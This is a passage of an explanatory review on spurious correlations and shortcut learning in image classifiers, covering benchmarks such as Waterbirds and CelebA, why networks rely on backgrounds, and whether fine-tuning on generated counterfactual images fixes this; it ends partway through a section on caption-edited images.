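# Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers and Whether Fine-Tuning on Generated Counterfactual Images Removes Them

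## What a spurious correlation is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "dog". A neural network, which is a function with millions of adjustable numbers (its weights), learns the classifier's rules from labelled example pictures, and those rules can draw on anything that goes along with the labels. Often they use the object itself, but sometimes they use the scenery behind it, and then the classifier fails when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a label and an image feature that holds in the training data but does not define the label. The resulting failure has several names, including shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated cues). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility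 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that each name belongs to a separate research community whose members mostly cite one another.

### The Waterbirds task

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the dataset usually used to illustrate a spurious correlation. The classifier must label each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The bird is called the *core feature* because it determines the label, and the background is called the *spurious feature* because it is only correlated with the label.

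Two labels and two backgrounds give four *groups*, a group being all the images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper on generating training images, list how many pictures fall into each:

| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
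| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, which are rare in training because they break the correlation. *Group labels* identify the group each image belongs to. Waterbirds needs no extra annotation to get them because its creators chose every background. For an ordinary photo collection, someone has to look at each image and record the background, which Delzer and Bender note is often infeasible.

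Sagawa and colleagues built the set by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with a pixel-level outline of each bird. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The backgrounds come from a second collection, Places. Water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

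For the validation and test sets, the same researchers dropped the 95% rule and put half of each kind of bird on each background, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. This also affects tuning, because researchers use the validation set to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and it would normally be as skewed as the training set. Anyone who tunes a method by its accuracy on the rare groups in the Waterbirds validation set is using group information, even if the method itself uses no group labels.

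According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field has yet to agree on a formal definition of a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is not about images, divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. Once the core part is known, the spurious part still carries information about the label during training but carries none in deployment. Taken literally, this definition would not count the background in Waterbirds as spurious, because the bird's species determines the label and the background adds no further information, even in training. The background helps only a classifier that recognizes birds imperfectly, as every real classifier does. An intervention test fits this case better. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual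 and Invariant Data Generation*, treat a factor as spurious if changing it would leave the correct label unchanged. The background meets this test because a gull placed in a forest is still a gull. The test also gives clear answers for the other datasets below.

### What average accuracy hides

Standard training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training images as small as possible:

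$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. Nothing in the formula mentions groups, but sorting the sum by group brings out what they count for:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \, L_g(\theta)$$

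where $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $L_g$ the average loss on them. The weights $n_g/n$ are the shares in the table. Landbirds on land carry 73% of the total and waterbirds on land 1.2%. The background is also a very good guide to the label. Without looking at the picture, the chance that a training image shows a waterbird is 23%. If the background is water it rises to 85%, and if the background is land it drops to 1.6%. Add that networks tend to fit simple cues such as background texture before complicated ones such as the shape of a bill, and the temptation is plain.

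Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and labels every picture with a water background "waterbird" and every picture with a land background "landbird". It correctly classifies 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds in the training set, or 95% of the 4,795 pictures. On the balanced test set, it correctly classifies 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds, or exactly 50% of the 5,794 pictures, the same as random guessing. Its accuracy is 100% for landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and 0% for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

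*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these group figures:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \text{accuracy}_g$$

The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, but its average accuracy of 95% suggests that it works well. The average would be even more misleading if only one group were misclassified. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would average 98.8% on data with the same mix of groups as the training set.

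A reporting convention adds to the confusion. Because the test set has artificial proportions, Sagawa and colleagues do not quote the plain average over test images. They weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the *training* set. By their convention the background-only classifier has an average test accuracy of 95%, not 50%. An "average accuracy" on Waterbirds may therefore describe a world in which the correlation still holds. (Some authors also give the average over a group-balanced set, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call adjusted accuracy. It would be 50% here.)

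Real networks do better than a classifier that uses only the background, though not always by much. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, in the standard way until it fitted every training picture, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, so fitting the rare training images perfectly did not make it as accurate on new ones. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, the average was 93.8%, only 3.5 points lower, but the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is 53 points lower and close to that of a background-only classifier.

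A method's apparent gain also depends on the baseline, which varies between papers. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% for standard training on Waterbirds in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. Luo and colleagues report 73.2% with the same network architecture. A new method that reached 75% would have gained 15 points on the 60.0% baseline and less than 2 on the 73.2% one.

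Nobody knows what mixture of groups a classifier will meet in use, so it makes sense to report accuracy on the worst group rather than, say, on the two minority groups together. Accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. Jo and colleagues give this as the reason for using the measure. This lower bound holds only while each group contains the same kind of pictures as before, and it covers only the groups that somebody thought to define. Whether raising worst-group accuracy means that the classifier has stopped using the background is a separate question.

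Worst-group accuracy is also noisy because it is computed from small samples. With 642 test waterbirds on land, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.9 points from sampling alone, and Sagawa and colleagues report a similar uncertainty. A difference of one or two points on a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### CelebA and MetaShift

CelebA is a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from hair that is not blond, and the spurious feature is gender. The 162,770 training images show 71,629 women who are not blond, 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Thus 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. This correlation comes from the photographs themselves and was not created by pasting images together. Gender alone cannot identify blond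 people, since most of the women are not blond either, but a classifier can use it to supplement the evidence from the hair. After standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a standard error of almost 4 points.

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts the photographs in Visual Genome, an older annotated collection, into 12,868 sets by what else is in the picture. Its cat-and-dog task is the part relevant to spurious correlations. In one version, most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors. Liang and Zou kept the total at 1,700 images and let the minority groups make up 12%, 6% or 1% of it. Worst-group accuracy under standard training was 71.5%, 70.1% and 56.2% respectively. In another version, the training cats are on sofas and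 beds, the training dogs are with benches and bikes, and the test animals are all with shelves, which never occur in training. The minority groups are therefore absent from training, and the "worst group" is whichever animal the classifier does worse on. MetaShift scores from different papers often come from different tests, because papers vary in which version they use and how many images it contains. For the shelf version, Luo and colleagues have 1,024 training images and *HSFM* (2026), a paper on a rival training method, has 1,123, while the indoor-outdoor version that Yang and colleagues use has 2,276.

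The three datasets also differ in whether they contain other imbalances. Yang and colleagues sorted twelve datasets by kind of imbalance and found that MetaShift has only a spurious correlation. CelebA also has too few blond people of either gender, and Waterbirds has too few waterbirds (23% of the training set) on any background. A method that only supplied more waterbirds might raise the score on Waterbirds without reducing the classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

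### How a diffusion model makes the missing pictures

Making each rare group in Waterbirds as large as its common counterpart would take 1,001 more images of waterbirds on land and 3,314 more of landbirds on water. Together that is 4,315 new images, nearly as many as the training set has now. The proposed solution is to generate them with a *diffusion model*.

A diffusion model is a generator that produces images by removing noise step by step. Its training runs backwards from that. Take a picture from a large captioned collection. In Stable Diffusion, the openly available model that Luo and colleagues use, an encoder first compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, $z$. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as $z$, and mix the two so that a small $t$ leaves the picture almost intact and a large $t$ leaves almost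 nothing but noise. Call the mixture $z_t$. Then ask the network to say what noise went in, given the mixture, the step and a numerical encoding $c$ of the caption. The loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z, \epsilon, t} \left[ \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c) \right\|_2^2 \right]$$

where $\epsilon_{\theta}$ is the network and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pictures, noise and steps. A network that can do this well can also generate. It starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, takes part of it away and repeats, and after the last step a decoder turns the numbers back into a picture. The caption steers every step, so the description "a waterbird in a forest" ought to lead to one. Nothing in the loss checks that it does. The formula measures only how well the network reconstructs pictures like those in its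 own training collection.

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Researchers may fine-tune the generator so that its output looks like the dataset they are studying. Luo and colleagues do this on the Waterbirds, CelebA or MetaShift training images, using the same noise-prediction loss and low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Researchers may also fine-tune the classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. The classifier usually starts with weights learned from ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning the classifier is meant to remove the spurious correlation, while fine-tuning the generator beforehand is optional.

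*Inpainting* regenerates a masked part of an image and keeps the rest. Chang and colleagues write the operation down in a form that covers any generator (theirs was of an older type than diffusion models). Let $r$ be a mask with the value 1 on the pixels of the object and 0 elsewhere, $\hat{x}$ the newly generated pixels, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. Replacing the background gives

$$x' = r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot \hat{x}$$

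and replacing the object gives

$$x' = (1 - r) \odot x + r \odot \hat{x}$$

In both cases the generator fills the gap so as to match the pixels that stay.

### Counterfactual images that keep the label and that change it

A *counterfactual image* shows what a picture would look like if one chosen factor were different. The two formulas produce two kinds, which need to be labelled differently in training. If the ocean behind a gull is replaced with a forest, the picture still shows a waterbird and keeps its label. If the gull is replaced with a sparrow, the picture shows a landbird and the label has to change. For the second kind, Chang and colleagues removed the object without putting another in its place, labelled the result "not this class" and penalised the network for any confidence in the old label. They masked plain rectangles because they found that a hole in the shape of the object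 could reveal what the object was.

In terms of the Waterbirds table, the gull in the forest and the sparrow over the ocean both land in a minority group. What differs is the comparison that each offers the classifier. The gull now appears twice with the same label and two backgrounds, which makes the background uninformative for that bird. The ocean appears twice with two labels, so only the bird can tell the two pictures apart. (Terminology is no help here. Chang and colleagues reserve "counterfactual" for images whose label changes and call the others "factual", whereas *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) applies "counterfactual" to images that keep their label.)

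*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* sets out the strict causal definition of a counterfactual, which requires a full model of how the data were generated. With such a model, one could change the background of a particular picture, hold everything else about it fixed, and compute the result. Nobody has such a model for photographs. An inpainted picture comes fairly close because the pixels it keeps are unchanged. A picture of a waterbird in a forest generated from a text description has no original, and the bird may differ from real waterbirds in pose, lighting, sharpness and much else besides the background.

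### The question and the rival answers

Researchers disagree about whether training on generated counterfactual images stops a classifier from relying on the background or only raises its score. Some think the problem is a shortage of certain pictures, which a generator can supply if given the right descriptions. Others trust only edits of real photographs, where the bird or the scene can be shown to be unchanged. Others propose using the classifier's errors to choose which images to generate. A further group would leave the images alone and change the training: group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and *last-layer retraining* (also called deep feature reweighting, DFR) freezes a trained network's features and refits only its final linear layer on group-balanced data. Sceptics add that generated images bring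 correlations of their own, including *generation artefacts*, traces of the generator that a classifier can detect and use as a cue. Much of the dispute depends on two measurements: how much of the improvement comes from the generated images rather than from the balancing, tuning and retraining that accompany them, and how closely worst-group accuracy tracks what the classifier actually uses.

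## Why classifiers learn the background, and where this has been found

Networks trained on Waterbirds tend to depend on the scenery, even though recognising the bird in every picture would give a lower training loss than using the scenery alone. Part of the reason is how the loss is distributed across the pictures as training goes on.

### Where the loss goes during training

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Under this loss, each image pushes the network's output toward the correct label with a strength of one minus that probability. The strength is 0.01 for an image whose correct label gets a probability of 99%, and 0.99 for one whose correct label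 gets 1%.

An untrained network gives each label about 50%, so all 4,795 images push about equally hard. In 4,555 of them the background goes with the correct label, and in the other 240 it goes with the wrong one. Weights that respond to waves or leaves therefore receive a strong and consistent push from the start. Suppose the network learns only this, and gives probability $p$ to whichever label the background suggests. The pushes cancel when

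$$4{,}555\,(1-p) = 240\,p$$

which gives $p = 0.95$. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to 0.199. The background alone has removed 71% of the loss, and three quarters of what remains comes from the 240 minority images.

The network can get rid of the remainder by learning to recognise birds, which would help on every picture. It can also memorise the 240 exceptions, by picking up some detail peculiar to each, such as a particular branch or patch of light. Either way the training loss goes to zero, the pushes fade, and learning stops. Only the first solution works on new pictures. A network with millions of weights has ample room for the second. (Real networks do some of both, and the case for last-layer retraining rests on evidence that they learn the bird features anyway.)

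Accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the object or the background, because both predict the label there. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on the training data and on test data drawn in the same way, but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both predicted the label equally well in the training set, so the network had no evidence that it should use shape. The Waterbirds training set does contain evidence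 against using the background, in its 240 exceptions, which raises the question of why training makes so little use of them.

### Memorisation or ease of extraction

One explanation is spare capacity. A network is *overparameterised* if it has more than enough weights to fit every training image. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied the size of their models while giving rare groups extra weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group, while the widest ones, which fitted the training set perfectly, misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, a small model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, against 42.4% for the best of the models large enough to fit everything. Average error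 fell as model size increased. Without the extra weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

They then built artificial data to find out what drives the effect. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. The same happened when they made the groups equal in size. Their explanation is that training settles on whichever solution requires the least memorising. They proved a version of this for a linear classifier with many irrelevant noise inputs, where memorising a training example means putting extra weight on the noise peculiar to it. Among all classifiers that fit the data, training converges to the one with the smallest total squared weight, $\|w\|^2$. For a classifier that uses only the spurious feature, and for any that uses only the core feature, the bounds are

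$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le a + b\,n_{\text{min}} \qquad\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c\,n$$

where $n_{\text{min}}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ the number of all examples, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first classifier has to memorise only the exceptions. The second has to memorise a fixed fraction of everything, because the core feature is noisy and sometimes misleads. To put rough numbers on it, a Waterbirds network that ignored the birds would have 240 images to memorise, while one that ignored the background and misjudged a tenth of the birds would have about 480. The theorem itself covers a much more lopsided case than Waterbirds, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, so for real images it is an illustration of the mechanism and no more.

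Under this theory, giving an image more weight does not add to the number of images a network must memorise, but discarding majority images makes the spurious solution require relatively more memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA. They kept only 3.4% of the training set, with groups of equal size, and a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. If the theory is right, adding new minority images should work for the same reason, without discarding data. The new images would have to differ from one another, since a network needs to memorise each image only once and would gain nothing from a hundred copies of the same 56 waterbirds.

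A second reason is that some features are easier for a network to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can pick it up from the input). They varied these properties independently in artificial data with two features, for instance by making one feature larger in scale. They compared the trained network with a statistically optimal classifier, because even an ideal classifier should use the background a little if the bird is hard to see. Deep networks relied on the more available feature more than was optimal, sometimes even when it was the less predictive of the two. This excess reliance grew with depth. The same result appeared with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative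 of the ResNet-50) tended to rely on whichever shape covered more pixels.

A background usually covers more pixels than a bird. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label in Waterbirds images while making the background more predictive. Accuracy on images where the bird and background did not match fell far more than it would have for the optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour restored some of the accuracy.

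These accounts conflict in places. In the artificial data that Sagawa's group used, the core and spurious features are equally easy to learn by design. Reliance on the spurious feature depends instead on how many exceptions the model must memorise, and it appears even in a linear model. Hermann's group proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a linear network has no availability bias and that a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity does. Their proof concerns a whole distribution of data, so there is no finite list of exceptions to memorise. The two groups also measure different things (error on the worst group in one case, departure from the optimum in the other), so both could be right about Waterbirds. Their accounts imply different remedies. If memorisation is the problem, the number of distinct minority images is what matters. If availability is the problem, shrinking or dulling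 the background should help even with the group sizes unchanged, as it did, and a classifier trained on a partly rebalanced set may still rely considerably on the background.

Later theory suggests that a shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are not fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with that correlation. On Waterbirds, the landbird majority acted as a second shortcut, which complicated the measurement. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so using the feature can improve performance on data that resemble the training set. Standard training can therefore meet its objective while relying on the spurious feature, because that objective does not cover data where the correlation changes.

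### Animals in unfamiliar places and swapped backgrounds

The best-known early evidence comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for cows on a beach.

Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement or heat. No photographer chooses the framing, and each camera's background stays nearly the same from picture to picture. They collected 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained on 13,553 images from ten locations and tested on images taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations. The classifier, an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet, misclassified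 19.06% of images from familiar locations and 41.04% from new ones. The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it does not explain the gap.

How much of it is the background is harder to say. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11, which suggests that the surroundings were responsible for a good part of it, but the error still more than doubled at new places. A new location also brings a different camera, angle and light. (Researchers still use these images: *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the Serengeti to test whether models carry over between continents.)

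Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. They grouped ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. To control for the rough edges that pasting leaves, which could lower accuracy by themselves, they compared two pasted sets. In one, each object sits on a background from another picture of its own class. In the other, the background comes from a random class and can mislead the network. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for those trained on only the nine classes.

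Networks trained on backgrounds with the object removed were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. Because they searched for the worst case, this figure doesn't measure how often a network fails in use.

The same researchers also tested a remedy similar to fine-tuning on generated counterfactual images, but they trained a network on objects cut out and pasted onto random backgrounds instead of using a generator. It scored 17.3 points higher on randomly mixed test pictures than a network trained on the originals, and only about 15% on backgrounds alone, barely above chance. It was also less accurate on the unaltered photographs. Training on more ordinary photographs, up to 16 times as many, hardly changed the gap. The researchers avoided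 filling holes in the images with a learned inpainting model because such a model might have learned to put an insect on a flower.

Adding noise to one region of a photograph can also reveal background reliance. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the parts of ImageNet pictures that show only a spurious feature. For loggerhead turtles, adding noise to the background but not the turtle reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1%. This is a striking example from one of many classes, not an average.

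### What changes with large pretrained models

These networks all learned from at most about a million labelled photographs. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures by matching each one to its caption. It can classify a picture without further training (*zero-shot* classification) by finding which written label fits it best. A training set this large might include enough gulls in forests to keep CLIP from relying on the background.

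*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP zero-shot on Waterbirds and found 88.3% accuracy for waterbirds on water and 70.1% for waterbirds on land. Landbirds scored 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP was not trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, so it must have learned the association between birds and backgrounds during pretraining.

CounterAnimal uses real photographs instead of cut-and-pasted images like those in Waterbirds. As *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, the dataset contains pictures of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-recording app iNaturalist, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models do markedly worse on the uncommon backgrounds, but Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that reliance on the background explains little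 of the drop. They blocked out parts of each picture inside CLIP to find which regions supported its answer, then sorted the errors by whether those regions lay on the animal or behind it. CLIP got 32.1% of the common-background pictures wrong and 46.6% of the uncommon ones, and background-driven errors account for little more than one point of that difference. Most mistakes were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that background reliance cannot explain the whole gap.

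The objection is a good one, though the sorting method may undercount errors caused by the background. If CLIP scores two similar cat species almost equally and the background decides between them, most of the evidence for its answer still comes from the cat, so the method counts the error as a confusion of species.

Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled test, COVAR, using an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from the editing itself, since the original photographs were unedited. Across 18 CLIP-type models, the larger ones were more accurate but no less prone to background-driven errors, which made up about 14–25% of mistakes for most models. When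 the object was smaller in the frame, that share rose to 28–51%, much as the pixel-count account would predict. Agarwal and colleagues also credit carefully filtered training data with reducing reliance on the background, but their figures are mixed. Among the smaller models with coarse image patches, background-driven errors made up 23.6% of mistakes for the one trained on filtered data, compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's original model.

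*From What to How* (2025) is more optimistic about CLIP, finding it more robust to spurious visual cues than ordinary linear classifiers. It also finds that larger versions of CLIP are more robust than smaller ones, and that the main weakness is written text in the image. The disagreement arises partly because the paper measures how well CLIP separates true members of a class from misleading pictures, while COVAR sorts the errors that remain.

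The broadest recent test, *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026), covers 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process a picture as a grid of patches) and CLIP. The researchers placed cut-out objects on 1,137 backgrounds and graded each pairing from closely related to very unlike. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 points between the two ends of that scale. All the pictures compared were pasted, so rough edges cannot explain the decline, which also survived controls for the object's size and position. The result does depend on how the mismatch is graded. The researchers took their grades from the weights of trained classifiers, and grades based on word meanings gave differently shaped curves. Backgrounds with buildings and furniture also sometimes reversed the trend.

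Bersch and colleagues found that one vision transformer sometimes gave the wrong final answer even when many individual patches pointed to the correct object. Using the patch evidence to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they had used to design the method. So at least some failures happen after the network has found the object, when it combines the evidence from the patches.

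### Data or training method

Self-supervised models also learn shortcuts, even though they train without class labels that a background could correlate with. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) traced which parts of two pictures made a model treat them as similar. For two garbage trucks, CLIP used a logo in the corner. For fish, CLIP and two models trained on pictures alone, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, used the people holding them. When every picture included a person and the classes were balanced, BarlowTwins' accuracy at telling types of fish apart fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

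One explanation is that the training method matters more than the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by recognising that two crops come from the same picture, and they can do this using only a person in the middle. An earlier paper, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), suggests that the data matters. It compared 89 models and found that they tended to depend most on spurious cues for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. That leaves about half the variation between classes unshared, so both the data and the training method seem to have an influence.

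Some cues are strong enough to trigger a label when the object is absent. The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 pictures of this kind for each of 100 classes. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested four classifiers on six of these classes. The classifiers labelled between 95% and 100% of the flagpole pictures "flagpole", although none of them contains a flagpole. For hummingbirds, the rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the classifier, so a cue that misleads one classifier may not mislead another.

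### Scanners and stains in pathology

In medical images, the "background" is often a trace of the hospital. Kauffmann and colleagues used chest X-rays from two collections to train a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its class-balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but this overall figure hid a high error rate on the more varied collection, where the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the images without COVID-19. The tracing showed that PubMedCLIP had been matching text printed on the scans.

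Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue that are stained to show the cells and scanned at high resolution. Stains and scanners vary between laboratories, and so does the share of samples with cancer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the hospital's scanner and stain as a naturally occurring spurious feature for detecting tumour cells in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals.

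Large pathology models are also affected by where and how a slide was scanned. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that they varied widely in how much the medical centre affected their output. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found scanner effects too. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) summarises further evidence, including a benchmark of 20 models across 34 centres in which the models were still sensitive to non-biological differences. It also describes a study that scanned identical slides on different machines. The models ranked the slides about equally well on each machine, but the probabilities they gave shifted. A hospital that sends every case above a fixed probability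 for further tests could therefore send different patients depending on which scanner it uses. Model size did not reliably predict robustness.

Accuracy also offers little guidance about a model's robustness. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) compared many models that predict a genetic property of tumours from stained slides, and found only a weak relation between a model's performance and its stability when the stain changed.

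### Spawrious and correlations between groups of classes

Real photographs rarely have the combinations of object and background an experimenter needs, so some benchmark builders now generate images instead. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2025) made about 152,000 realistic images with a text-to-image model and used a captioning model to discard those that did not show the intended content. The benchmark has easy, medium and hard versions, and leading methods for raising worst-group accuracy perform poorly on it.

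Spawrious has two settings. In the one-to-one setting, each class is paired with one background, as in Waterbirds. In the many-to-many setting, a group of classes is paired with a group of backgrounds. Suppose that in training, bulldogs and corgis appear in deserts and jungles, while labradors and dachshunds appear on snow and beaches. The background narrows the four breeds to two, so the classifier needs the dog's features only to choose between those two. If it is then shown a bulldog on snow, it may well choose between labrador and dachshund. A classifier can therefore learn real features of the object and still rely partly on the background, and a two-class task like Waterbirds cannot isolate this mixture.

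Lynch and colleagues use generated pictures for every class and background. A classifier therefore cannot tell the groups apart by detecting which pictures are synthetic, as it could if someone added generated waterbirds to a training set of photographs.

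## The case for generating the missing images from descriptions

A classifier that labels a gull in a forest "landbird" has had very few images of gulls in forests to learn from. Supporters of generated training data see this shortage as the main problem and doubt that reweighting can make up for it. Giving each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 19 times its normal weight would make them count as much as the 1,057 on water, but the network would still train on the same 56 pictures. Luo and colleagues argue that repeating images in this way can reduce diversity and encourage overfitting. A text-to-image model has learned what gulls and forests look like from a huge collection of captioned images, so it can combine the two in new pictures. *From Fake to Real* (2023) presents using such models to fill out underrepresented groups as a promising direction.

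The argument fits the memorisation account that Sagawa's group proposed. It also depends on the generator producing varied images that show the requested combination. The proposals below differ mainly in their method for choosing what to request.

### Altering captions to find weaknesses

*Reinforcing Pre-Trained Models Using Counterfactual Images* (Li, Togo and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest method. It alters the captions of some photographs, generates new images to match, finds where the classifier fails, and fine-tunes it on those images. The image-generation procedure comes from *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), which developed it to test classifiers rather than train them.

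A captioning model first describes a labeled photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one element of the description: the main subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a photo might become a sketch). Prabhu and colleagues trained the language model for this task on about 600 examples from GPT-3.5. A filter discards edits that are too close in meaning to the correct label, so that the label remains true. Stable Diffusion then generates an image from the new caption. To preserve the layout, it starts from noise that would reproduce the original photograph and reuses some of the internal maps that link words to regions of the picture. Unlike inpainting, this regenerates every pixel, so details unrelated to the caption edit can change too.

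Li and colleagues tried this on three networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. They used four classes (dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt and ski) from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy). Accuracy was 9.5 to 42.3 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals. The largest drop was ResNet-50's on howler monkeys, from 82.7% to 40.4%. The researchers acknowledge that some of their edits may be unrealistic, which may explain part of the drop.

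For the repair, they froze everything except the final classification layer and fine-tuned that layer on the altered images. They then mixed its new weights $\theta_1$ with the original weights $\theta_0$, so that the network would not forget its other classes:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

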